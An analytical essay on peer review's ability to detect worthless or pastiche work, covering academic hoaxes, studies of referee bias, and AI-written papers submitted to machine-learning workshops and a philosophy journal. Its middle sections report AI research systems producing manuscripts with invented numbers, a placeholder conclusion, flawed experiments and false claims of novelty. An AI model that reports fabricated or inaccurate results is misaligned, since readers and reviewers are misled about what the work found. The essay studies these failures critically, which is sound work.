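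In 2016 the journal *Badiou Studies* retracted a hoax article that it said had gone through peer review. The journal is devoted to the work of Alain Badiou, a French philosopher who holds that set theory, a branch of mathematics, is the fundamental account of what exists. Two other philosophers, Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse, revealed that they had placed the article, which used Badiou's set-theoretical vocabulary to discuss gender. In Retraction Watch's *Philosophy journal spoofed, retracts hoax article* (2016), a spokesperson for the journal blamed the lapse partly on the pressures of running an independent journal and partly on the experimental nature of that issue.

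Of the hoaxes, this one comes closest to competent pastiche in philosophy. Huneman and Barberousse explain that the words in such writing are "tags" that echo the master's phrases without making sense by themselves, and that free association replaces inference. Still, it's one article at one small journal, and most others would have rejected it for the style that got it accepted there. A referee for *Ethics* would hardly need to check the argument before rejecting a page about the "count-as-one". A pastiche of the kind of paper *Ethics* publishes would have numbered premises and replies to objections, so its emptiness would be harder to see.

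Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian worked on a much larger scale. Over ten months they wrote 20 papers for journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields, each built around a conclusion that they considered absurd or unethical. The press exposed them before they had finished. They gave the tally in Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018):

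- Journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them.
- Another seven papers were still in play. Two were awaiting a decision after revision, one was under its first review, and four were between journals.
- The authors had given up on the remaining six.

One of the published papers, about sexual behaviour among dogs in parks, received a special honour from its journal. Four journals invited the fictitious authors to referee other people's work.

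Seven out of 20 is not an acceptance rate, because the authors could revise a rejected paper and send it elsewhere, so they made more than 20 submissions. None of their earliest papers reached referees. In *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020), Mikko Lagerspetz finds that journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other researchers cite their articles) were more likely to reject the papers. Papers that claimed to report data did better than those that did not. This affects what we can infer, because a referee has little chance of spotting invented observations in a well-written report, and a paper that contains them may look like a real contribution.

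Other critics doubt that the papers were as absurd as reported. Geoff Cole reread them for *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023) and found them much milder than their authors' later descriptions. The authors had said that one paper proposed training men like dogs, but the paper describes the dog training as "purely metaphorical". Another supposedly recommended chaining white students to the floor, but it actually suggested inviting them to sit on the floor or wear light chains, in an exercise they could refuse. Readers may still find these proposals silly, but a referee who passed them was approving something milder than the newspapers described.

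One of the seven acceptances came from *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, for a paper arguing that hoaxes and satire aimed at social-justice scholarship are unethical. Since it had no data, it's the best match for the papers that concern us. It also shows how hard these cases are to score, because somebody could hold that view sincerely and defend it well, and the argument isn't bad just because its authors didn't believe it.

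Lagerspetz notes that the hoaxers, who came from neighbouring disciplines, quickly learned to write acceptable articles by closely following the referees' advice, until it became hard to say where the hoax ended and a serious paper began. This seems more important for AI-written work than the number of acceptances, because a person with a language model could revise a paper within an hour of receiving the reports, without needing to understand them.

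The biggest hoax mostly tested publishers rather than referees. John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, sent a fake and obviously flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. He drew 167 of them from a directory of open-access journals, 121 from a list of suspected predatory publishers and 16 from both, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). By the time he published, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it and 29 seemed defunct. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62 per cent accepted it.

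But Bohannon reported that well over half of those decisions showed no sign that anybody had reviewed the paper. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that identified any of the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. So the low standards of some journals explain much of his result, and referees' failure to spot errors explains less. Anyone who treats "peer reviewed" as a mark of quality for AI-written papers should therefore first check that the journal has referees and that its editors heed them.

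### The missing comparison

Almost none of these hoaxes included sincere papers for comparison. Suppose the journals that took 7 of the 20 hoax papers would also have taken 7 of 20 sincere papers by unknown authors. Then acceptance by those journals would be no evidence of whether a paper was a hoax. If they would have taken 14 of the sincere papers, acceptance would still be some evidence that a paper was sincere. The hoaxers' results would be the same in both cases. The hoaxers concede in Areo that their study was not "particularly controlled", but they go on to draw conclusions about entire fields.

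al-Gharbi (2018) contrasts the affair with earlier tests of referees' bias, going back to the 1970s, most of which did have control groups. A similar complaint applies to Bohannon. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, points out that nobody can blame open-access journals in particular without sending the same paper to subscription journals, although he expected that they would have come out better.

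The hoaxes show that referees sometimes accept papers whose authors meant them to be worthless, so passing review doesn't guarantee quality. But the hoaxes don't show how often this happens, and neither will any AI-written paper that passes review without a proper comparison.

### Good papers that journals turned away

The classic experiment on wrongful rejections is Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci's *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982). They took 12 articles that psychologists at prestigious American departments had published a year and a half to almost three years earlier, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. Three were recognised. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight, often because the referees saw serious flaws in the methods.

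The usual interpretation is prestige bias. These journals told referees who the authors were, and referees judged an unknown author at an unknown institute more harshly than a well-known one. Levy isn't troubled by this, because he regards an author's standing as evidence and thinks journals lack room for all the excellent papers they receive.

But chance alone may explain the result. If a journal rejects 80 per cent of its submissions and its second decision is unrelated to its first, it will reject about seven out of nine. In Peters and Ceci's study, eight were rejected. At NeurIPS, the second committee reversed about half of the first one's acceptances, a rate that would mean four or five rejections out of nine. Nine papers are too few to separate prejudice from randomness, and the study had no comparison group of resubmissions that kept the famous names.

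Levy's defence also has a weak point. The second set of referees said that the papers' methods were seriously flawed. Scarce space would explain the rejections if they had instead called the papers good but not exciting enough. They may have been right about the methods, in which case the experiment belongs with the planted errors, as evidence that the first referees let bad papers through. Peters and Ceci showed that one set of referees had made a mistake, but we cannot tell from their design which one.

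In a larger study, *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals and used later citations to assess the journals' decisions. Of these manuscripts, 808 were eventually published. On the whole, the journals had judged sensibly. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than papers that referees had seen, and papers that referees scored higher tended to receive more. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

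Low acceptance rates explain part of this result, which people often quote as damning. These journals accept very few papers, so they reject most papers of every kind. If they had chosen 7 per cent of the 808 at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 more than a third of the time. Still, the journals showed no sign of being able to pick out the very best papers, which fits how the NeurIPS committees chose their talks. For philosophy, the 12 desk rejections are more troubling, because most submissions are desk-rejected.

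Philosophy journals have also rejected work that later proved influential. Levy recounts that Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), a book about how practical stakes affect what we know, grew out of a paper that three of the four most prestigious philosophy journals had rejected. The book became one of the most cited works in those journals. Several journals also turned down "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that started an area of research.

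Levy replies that the referees could not have used a paper's later success as evidence of its merit. Some of that success is also luck, since a debate may take off because a prominent philosopher happened to write a response. This seems right, and the stories also have a simpler problem. We hear about rejected papers that became famous, but nobody has counted the papers that were rightly rejected or the good ones that were never published.

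### Novelty

An insight is new by definition, so it would be a problem if referees disliked novelty. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues tested this with grant proposals for medical research in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who scored about 15 each without knowing who had written them. The referees gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, meaning those that combined research topics in ways not found in the existing literature, and to proposals close to their own expertise.

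Specialists may be harsher because they see more problems, in which case an editor should value their severity, or because they have a stake in the accepted way of doing things. Either way, the referees best able to recognise a new argument about promising will probably judge it most harshly.

Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, by contrast, found that journals were more likely to accept novel papers. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing? Evidence from Peer Review at 49 Journals* (2022) covers over 27,000 submissions, mostly to two biology journals and the rest to 47 journals published by the Institute of Physics. The researchers measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of references were. The most novel fifth of submissions were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novelty even among papers that referees had rated alike.

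The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An unfamiliar idea is a risk in a grant proposal because nobody has done the work yet, whereas a finished paper can show that the idea worked. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that papers whose references were mostly conventional had a bigger advantage, of 16.3 points. Journals seem to favor an unusual combination in an otherwise conventional paper. And because authors chose where to submit, the novel papers that reached these journals may simply have been better.

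We can learn little about novelty in ethics from either result. A language model can produce unusual pairings of references on request, so if philosophy editors rewarded them, pastiche would benefit too. A paper in moral philosophy can also be very novel while citing the same work as everyone else. Such a paper is more often hard to accept because of its conclusion than because of its references.

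### Unwelcome results

Michael Mahoney tested how referees treat conclusions they dislike. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), he asked 75 referees of a behavioural psychology journal to judge a manuscript about the effects of rewarding people for an activity. Many psychologists of other schools believed that rewards destroy a person's interest in the activity itself, while behaviourists tended not to. Every version of the manuscript described the same experimental procedure, but some reported results that supported the behaviourist view, some reported results that contradicted it, and others gave mixed results or left the results out.

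The referees strongly favoured the versions that agreed with their views, and they rated the same methods as worse when the results contradicted those views. The versions differed only in whether the referees would welcome the conclusion, which gives a comparison that the hoaxes lacked.

Mahoney had also accidentally left a small inconsistency in the manuscript. Referees who disliked the results noticed it far more often than those who liked them. This sort of bias is difficult to catch because the criticism was correct. An editor who checked a hostile report would have found the mistake, but could not have known that the same referee would have missed it if they had liked the results.

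Referees who read welcome conclusions less critically than unwelcome ones may therefore both pass faulty papers and reject good ones. They will pass pastiche that flatters the field. The grievance hoaxers say this is how they succeeded, though they never submitted the same papers with the politics reversed. When these referees search every line of an unwelcome paper, they will find a gap, because every paper has one. An editor could not correct both mistakes by telling referees to be stricter or more lenient, because the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

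### When the conclusion counts against the premises

Moral philosophers might object that they are entitled to do what Mahoney's referees did. An unexpected result doesn't make an experiment's methods worse, but a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. This inference is valid, and referees with no data to consult use it constantly.

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) contains a good example. A couple who had planned to have no children accept a rich man's money to conceive a child who will be his slave. The child's life will be hard but still worth living. Now consider this argument:

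1. An act wrongs somebody only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. The child would otherwise never have existed, and is not worse off for existing.
3. So the couple do not wrong the child.

Nearly everyone who reads this thinks the couple do something terrible to the child. The first premise sounded like common sense, but it's reasonable to conclude that it is false, or at least needs major revision, because we are more sure of our judgment about the case than of the principle, and that judgment doesn't depend on the principle.

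A referee who rejects a paper for presenting this argument is confusing whether the conclusion is true with whether the argument is valuable. The conclusion is almost certainly false, but the paper shows that a natural idea about harm has an intolerable implication, and competent people should change their minds about that idea as a result. That is an insight by any sensible definition. A referee can fairly criticise an author for believing an absurd conclusion, but the absurdity is a poor reason to reject the argument.

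As a rough example, suppose that before reading a paper, a referee thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its premises are all true and a 5 per cent chance that its conclusion is true. For simplicity, suppose also that she sees no connection between the premises and the conclusion. Her probabilities then divide as follows.

| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 3.5% | 66.5% |
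| Some premise false | 1.5% | 28.5% |

The paper proves that the premises entail the conclusion, which eliminates the top right-hand cell. The remaining cells add up to 33.5 per cent. Her probability should now be 5 / 33.5, or about 15 per cent, for the conclusion and 3.5 / 33.5, or about 10 per cent, for the premises. She is right to keep disbelieving the conclusion and to infer that a premise is false. But she has learned a great deal, because she used to believe all the premises, and even the conclusion is now three times as likely as before.

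If she had instead given the premises 95 per cent and the conclusion 20, then by the same calculation the proof should raise her confidence in the conclusion to 83 per cent. So whether an implausible conclusion defeats an argument depends on how her confidence in the premises compares with her confidence that the conclusion is false. A referee who rejects every argument with an implausible conclusion will also reject the ones that could have shown her to be mistaken.

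It is hard for referees to know how much weight to give their own sense that a conclusion is implausible. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay, which he never published, arguing roughly that the law should not punish acts that harm nobody, that sex between men harms nobody, and that the law should therefore not punish it. Most of his contemporaries would have been certain that the conclusion was false, and an eighteenth-century referee could have validly inferred that at least one premise was false too. We think the referee would have been wrong, because he would have trusted a conviction that came largely from custom and disgust.

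This suggests a test, though it's hard to apply. A conviction counts heavily against an argument if we have reason to think we wouldn't hold it if it were false. It counts for much less if upbringing or self-interest would have produced it anyway, and for very little if the paper gives a good explanation of why we would be wrong about this particular point. People's revulsion at the slave-child contract seems to pass the test, because it fits with nearly everything else we believe about how to treat people. Many cases are less clear. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues from a modest-looking principle about preventing bad things to the conclusion that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. Half a century later, philosophers still disagree about whether to reject the principle because of that conclusion or accept that people in rich countries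 are wrong to give so little.

Having more referees won't help much here. When committees make different mistakes, one may accept an unusual paper that another rejected. But if the whole profession shares a conviction, every committee will agree that a conclusion against it is absurd, so submitting the paper elsewhere won't help.

Referees have more reason to be suspicious of a surprising conclusion when a machine wrote the paper. Most philosophers defend a few surprising claims in a career and have thought about each for years. Somebody with a language model can ask for a thousand valid arguments for shocking conclusions and submit the one that looks best. Some of those arguments will have plausible premises that include a falsehood that is very hard to see, and choosing the most persuasive argument for a false conclusion is an efficient way to find them. The 70 per cent in the table would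 then be too high, even if each premise looked fine to the referee.

Levy argues in his discussion of hoaxes that suspicion can also distort a referee's judgment. A referee who looks for signs of insincerity will find them, since any footnote or turn of phrase can seem to confirm the worry, and each apparent confirmation makes the next one easier to see. He expects this to harm counterintuitive and politically contentious papers most, because people expect hoaxes to take those forms. He also thinks that warier referees would mostly reject more papers of every kind, while becoming little better at detecting the fraudulent ones. Levy was writing about a handful of pranksters, and he recommended that referees keep trusting authors as long as hoaxes stayed rare. He added that if worthless submissions ever became common for some other reason, referees would grow more suspicious whether they meant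 to or not.

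## What did the AI-written papers accepted at machine-learning workshops show?

Levy worried about how referees would judge papers if they came to expect worthless submissions. Early in 2025, the referees of a small machine-learning workshop had some reason to be wary, because the organisers had told them that AI had written a few of the papers. The referees didn't know which ones, and they gave one of them scores high enough for acceptance.

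*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes a trial of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The trial took place at a workshop attached to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Researchers present preliminary work at workshops, and standards are lower than at the main conference. The trial was a year old when the article appeared, and today's language models are far more capable than the ones it used. It matters here mostly for what it shows about referees.

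### How the system wrote a paper

A person gives The AI Scientist a broad topic, and a program then calls on existing language models for each step of a research project:

1. A model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that look too much like existing work.
2. A model writes code for the experiments, and the program runs it. If the code crashes, the model tries to repair it. Several versions run side by side, another model checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels, and the most promising version becomes the starting point for the next round.
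3. A model turns the notes and results into a conference paper, adds citations from a literature search, and revises the draft.
4. An AI referee scores the finished paper.

The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. An earlier version of the system needed a person to supply working code to start from, but the version in the trial wrote its own.

### How people chose three papers

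*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by the system's makers, describes how they chose three papers to submit. They gave the system the theme of a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects disappointing results in deep learning, and it proposed about 20 ideas. They then reworded their instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea.

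Nobody edited the text, code or results, but choosing the manuscripts took some expertise. Lu and colleagues say they looked for an idea that suited the workshop, code that implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and correct formatting. Referees usually have to trust that an author's code does what the paper describes, but in this trial people who understood the code had checked it before any referee saw the paper.

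Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Lu and colleagues add that the papers would have existed in exactly the same form without selection, only alongside many others. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a machine wrote them, but it doesn't help us estimate how often the system writes an acceptable paper. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to see whether it could produce at least one, and weren't trying to find out how often it would.

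### What the referees knew and decided

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including the three from the system. Its organisers, ICLR's leaders and a university ethics board had agreed to the trial. Referees were warned that some papers might be AI-written and could decline to review them. It's hard to say how the warning affected the scores. The most hostile referees may have opted out, which would have helped the AI-written papers, but those who stayed may have read everything more warily.

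One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its mean of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers fell short of the threshold.

The workshop never formally accepted the successful paper. The makers had arranged beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, because researchers had not yet agreed whether to publish such work or how to label it. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers therefore skipped the final stage of review, when they could still have rejected the paper. They later told the makers that they would very probably have accepted it.

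### The errors that the makers found

The paper was about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to work out 2 + 3 and 4 × 5 ought to manage 2 + 4 × 5. The system added a penalty during training that discouraged the network's internal representations from changing much between one symbol and the next. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made the network worse. The workshop wanted clear explanations of failures like this, and referees praised the paper for providing one.

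The makers then reviewed the paper and its code themselves. They found an overlap of about 57 per cent between the network's training data and its test data. This is a serious fault in a study of new combinations, because a network can answer questions it saw in training without generalising. One caption misdescribed its graph, and another graph contradicted the text about which network did better. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

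Yamada and colleagues print two of the three referees' reports. Neither mentions the overlap, understandably, since finding it meant going through the code or the data. Another error was easier to see. The makers complained that the paper was unclear about where the penalty applied, so that readers might think it acted on the network's running memory (its "hidden states") when it acted on the representations of the input. The referee who gave the highest score, a 7, summarised the method in this mistaken way and called the idea interesting, though the paper hadn't tested that version of it.

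The reviewer in the other printed report gave the paper a 6 and chose a confidence rating of 2 out of 5, defined as "quite likely that the reviewer did not understand central parts of the paper".

The referees sensibly asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, tests on other kinds of network, and tasks beyond artificial arithmetic. But a referee can make all of these criticisms after reading the text once.

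Philosophy referees have one advantage over machine-learning referees, because a false premise or an invalid step is in the paper itself and not hidden in code. But the planted errors that medical referees mostly missed were also in the papers they reviewed, so this advantage may not help much.

The makers called the paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop and said that none of the three met the main conference's standard. That assessment seems generous to the accepted paper. It falls somewhere between an insight and competent pastiche, because it tested a somewhat interesting idea but reported a result that the test could not properly support.

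### What one success in three establishes

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main ICLR conference that year. If each of the three AI-written papers had the same chance as any other submission, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance was 97 per cent (1 − 0.3³). If each paper had only a 15 per cent chance, the chance of at least one acceptance would still have been 39 per cent. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI-written papers' success rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent, and it applies only to manuscripts that experts had picked from the system's output.

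The high acceptance rate also limits how strongly acceptance can indicate that a paper is sound. Suppose 30 per cent of the workshop's submissions were sound. Even if the workshop accepted all of them, they would make up only 43 per cent of accepted papers (30 / 70).

Still, one example is enough to show that something is possible, even if it was the best of many manuscripts. Three experts found a paper written entirely by AI acceptable, and they knew that some of the submissions were AI-written. Another set of referees might have decided differently. In 2021, NeurIPS committees disagreed with about half of each other's acceptances, although referees should agree more often at a workshop that accepts most papers.

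The trial can't show whether referees distinguish good AI-written papers from bad ones. Testing this would require submitting AI-written papers of known quality, including some that experts had already judged worthless. The makers had plenty of rejected manuscripts that might have worked, but they understandably didn't want to burden volunteers with them.

### Other systems, and how much people helped

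Two other start-ups, Intology and Autoscience, also announced AI-written papers at ICLR workshops that spring. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that, unlike Sakana, they had not told the conference's leaders beforehand. Their referees therefore had no warning that any submission might be AI-written. This made for a cleaner test of blinded review, but the referees were volunteers who hadn't agreed to take part in it.

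Intology's system, Zochi, produced two workshop papers. An expanded version of one, about getting chatbots to break their rules over the course of a conversation, later appeared at the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which accepts roughly one paper in five. Intology says people checked the results, made the figures and fixed minor errors and formatting. If that is accurate, an AI-written paper passed a much stricter review than Sakana's had, within months of it. But the only evidence of how much people contributed comes from Intology, which sells the system.

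Autoscience's system, Carl, had papers accepted in ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Sakana AI, a competitor, almost certainly refers to these papers in a footnote to its post, though it doesn't name the system. Sakana says that people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations. It also says that the referees on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers. Sakana had an obvious interest in these details, but they show how little "passed peer review" can mean when a venue is free to overrule its referees.

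Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou and colleagues at Stanford organised in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of each paper. Human co-authors had to state how much they had contributed at each stage, from the hypothesis to the writing. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. AI referees reviewed the submissions first, and human experts then looked at the highest-scoring papers. The disclosures are a useful model for specifying what "AI-written" means in a given case. The acceptances provide little evidence about human referees, who never saw most of the submissions.

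### What closer inspection found

The most detailed independent test was of the first version of The AI Scientist, from 2024. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the system research how to make recommendation software use less energy. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One manuscript still had a placeholder where its conclusions should have been.

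In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare several settings of a method for testing software, but its code used the same setting every time. It also did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared to beat the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because the new method is designed to save energy and cannot give better results.

The system also labelled all 12 ideas as new. The researchers had supplied two of them and knew they were old, and a third was a familiar technique called micro-batching. The system had searched the literature, but Beel and colleagues think it mostly matched keywords, which would miss an old idea under a new name.

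They tested one research topic with a language model from May 2024, and a later version of the system produced the workshop paper. Any referee would have noticed a missing conclusion, but the most serious fault in the workshop paper was in the data, where referees were unlikely to look. If this pattern is general, the errors that referees catch may disappear faster than the ones they miss as systems improve, though two versions of one system can't establish that.

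Originality is difficult to judge, even for experts who are trying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research proposals. They told the experts to assume that each proposal might have a source and to look for it, rather than to score the proposal's novelty. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the proposals either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the original papers' authors. Plagiarism software missed them because the wording was new.

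Some human proposals would no doubt fail the same search. What referees are asked to do matters, because they can judge from memory whether a paper seems new to them but have to search to find out where its ideas came from. Journals rarely ask for this search, which takes much longer. It would be just as useful in moral philosophy, where an old distinction can easily reappear with new names and a new example.

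### Ideas that lost their lead

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language-technology researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others scored them alongside ideas from a language model, without knowing which were which. A model had rewritten all the ideas in the same style so that the writing would not reveal their source. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel, with a mean score of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas.

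For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the model. Each participant spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about the results. When blinded referees scored the papers, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty and excitement, and the AI ideas lost their earlier lead.

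So blinded experts can prefer an idea and then change their minds when they see what it leads to. In moral philosophy, carrying out an idea means working out the full argument and testing it against objections and other cases, which may reveal that a striking thesis is empty. A referee who sees only the finished paper has to trust that the author or model did this honestly.

The ideas in those studies came from a 2024 model, but a more recent test suggests the difficulty persists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

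There were only two cases, and the authors had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them less patient with someone else's. But they had spent months on these problems, so they were better placed than almost any referee to see what was missing. An editor with an AI-written paper on the ethics of promising usually can't find a referee who has just spent a year on the same argument.

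### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

Editors and referees have often treated polish as a rough guide to good work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 (papers posted online without waiting for a journal). To identify AI-assisted papers, they had an early ChatGPT model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the human authors', and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts.

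They measured the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Long sentences and long words both lower the score. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed its sign, so that a higher number meant more complex prose. They then checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

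Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal, as did other measures of style, such as the amount of promotional language.

The formula is an imperfect measure of polish because it counts syllables, so it can rate a pompous paper as more sophisticated than a lucid one. Kusumegi and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector misses authors who heavily edit a model's output. Among the papers it catches, complex prose may therefore be a sign that the authors changed the model's draft very little. If so, the reversal has more to do with careless authors than with how models affect good papers.

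The reversal is a problem for blinded review. A referee who knew which papers were AI-assisted could treat elaborate prose in them as a warning. A blinded referee doesn't know whether to count it for or against a paper. As AI-assisted papers become more common, the two tendencies cancel out, and referees can infer less from a paper's style.

The study's other main result was that researchers posted between 36 and 60 per cent more papers after they began using language models, depending on the repository. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, give a strong reason to doubt it. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's first use of a model to the first month in which their detector flagged one of the author's abstracts. But the detector has more chances to flag an author in a month when they post more papers. If it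 flags 20 per cent of papers at random, it has a 20 per cent chance of flagging an author who posts one paper that month, and a 49 per cent chance of flagging one who posts three. The months just before the first flag will also look unusually quiet, because the detector flagged nothing in them.

To show how much this matters, Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". Authors' apparent productivity rose about as much after they used one of these words as it had after they used a language model. This criticism doesn't affect the reversal, which comes from comparing papers with one another and doesn't depend on when anyone first used a model.

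### What one journal found in its own files

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, an editorial in the management journal *Organization Science*, examined 6,957 submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026 and how its editors handled them. Submissions had risen by 42 per cent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and papers containing AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the rise.

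The editors ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. The results below are for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, as a share of decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24.5% |
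| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15.3% |

Unlike most of the hoaxes, these figures include a comparison group. Papers in the first row were almost four times as likely to receive an invitation to revise as papers in the last. Most of that difference arose before any referee saw the papers. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows a much smaller gap among papers that went out for review and received a decision. Its bottom figure is based on only 15 successful papers, and about a third of the heavily AI-written papers sent to referees had no recorded decision, so that figure could easily change. Still, editors seem to have done most of the filtering. Philosophy journals also rely heavily on desk rejection, so the same could happen there.

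Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were mostly reacting to weak content, because few editors would have recognised AI-written text at the time. That is plausible for 2023 but less so for the later submissions, because by then anyone who handled dozens of papers a month had probably learned to spot the style.

When they compared papers by the same authors, the AI score no longer made a detectable difference to the decision. The table may therefore show that authors with weaker papers rely more on language models, rather than that the models make papers weaker. A good moral philosopher who let a model write up a good idea might do far better than the bottom row suggests.

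The editorial uses the same Flesch formula as Kusumegi and colleagues but treats a low score as a sign of bad writing. At *Organization Science*, more readable papers were slightly less likely to be desk-rejected, whereas among the human-written preprints in Kusumegi and colleagues' study, papers with more complex prose did better. In both studies, AI-assisted text scored as harder to read, which doesn't fit the common assumption that a model will at least make a paper clearer.

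Gartenberg and colleagues also looked for the papers that the journal had rejected. They couldn't find most of them, probably because many were still under review at other journals. Of the papers with the highest AI scores, 1.9 per cent had appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8 per cent of those with the lowest, though none had appeared in a selective one. The 1.9 per cent is about eight papers, so the difference could be due to chance. It is also what we would expect if people who can produce papers with little effort keep submitting them until a journal accepts them.

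## What happened when AI-written philosophy reached editors and referees?

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a peer-reviewed journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Its editors knew this when they published it, unlike the editors of *Social Text* and *Badiou Studies*, who published hoaxes unknowingly. Later that month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-written work.

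### Who did what

The article's only listed author is Simon Goldstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, who mentions Claude in the acknowledgements. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post at Daily Nous, he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

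People contributed much more to this article than to Sakana AI's workshop paper, whose text nobody edited, but in both cases an expert checked the AI's work before submitting it. Goldstein corrected errors that someone who knew less philosophy might have left in. The article therefore shows what a capable philosopher can produce with Claude, which may be much better than what someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one would get from it.

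It is also hard to say whose ideas they were. Suppose a philosopher gives a model the thesis that the doctor in the earlier example, who has one dose of a drug, need not toss a coin, and the model's draft adds the nurse who assigned the beds by lot. The argument is worth reading because of the nurse, so the insight came from the model, even though a human supplied the thesis. If the philosopher had thought of the nurse and asked the model to write the paper around her, the insight would have been human. Goldstein's list of tasks is consistent with both possibilities.

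In the introduction to his post, Goldstein explains how he and Claude produced the article but doesn't state its thesis, and published assessments of the argument by specialists are hard to find. For now, there is no good basis for calling the article either an insight or competent pastiche. Citing its acceptance by a respected journal to settle the matter would be circular, because the dispute is about how much such an acceptance proves.

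Both Goldstein and the journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, described the publication as an experiment. It is unclear when Brennan learned of Claude's part in the article, and whether the referees knew at all. If the referees didn't know, they gave the kind of blinded verdict the proposal relies on, though for only one article. If they did know, they may have been harsher than usual, or curious to see such an article in print.

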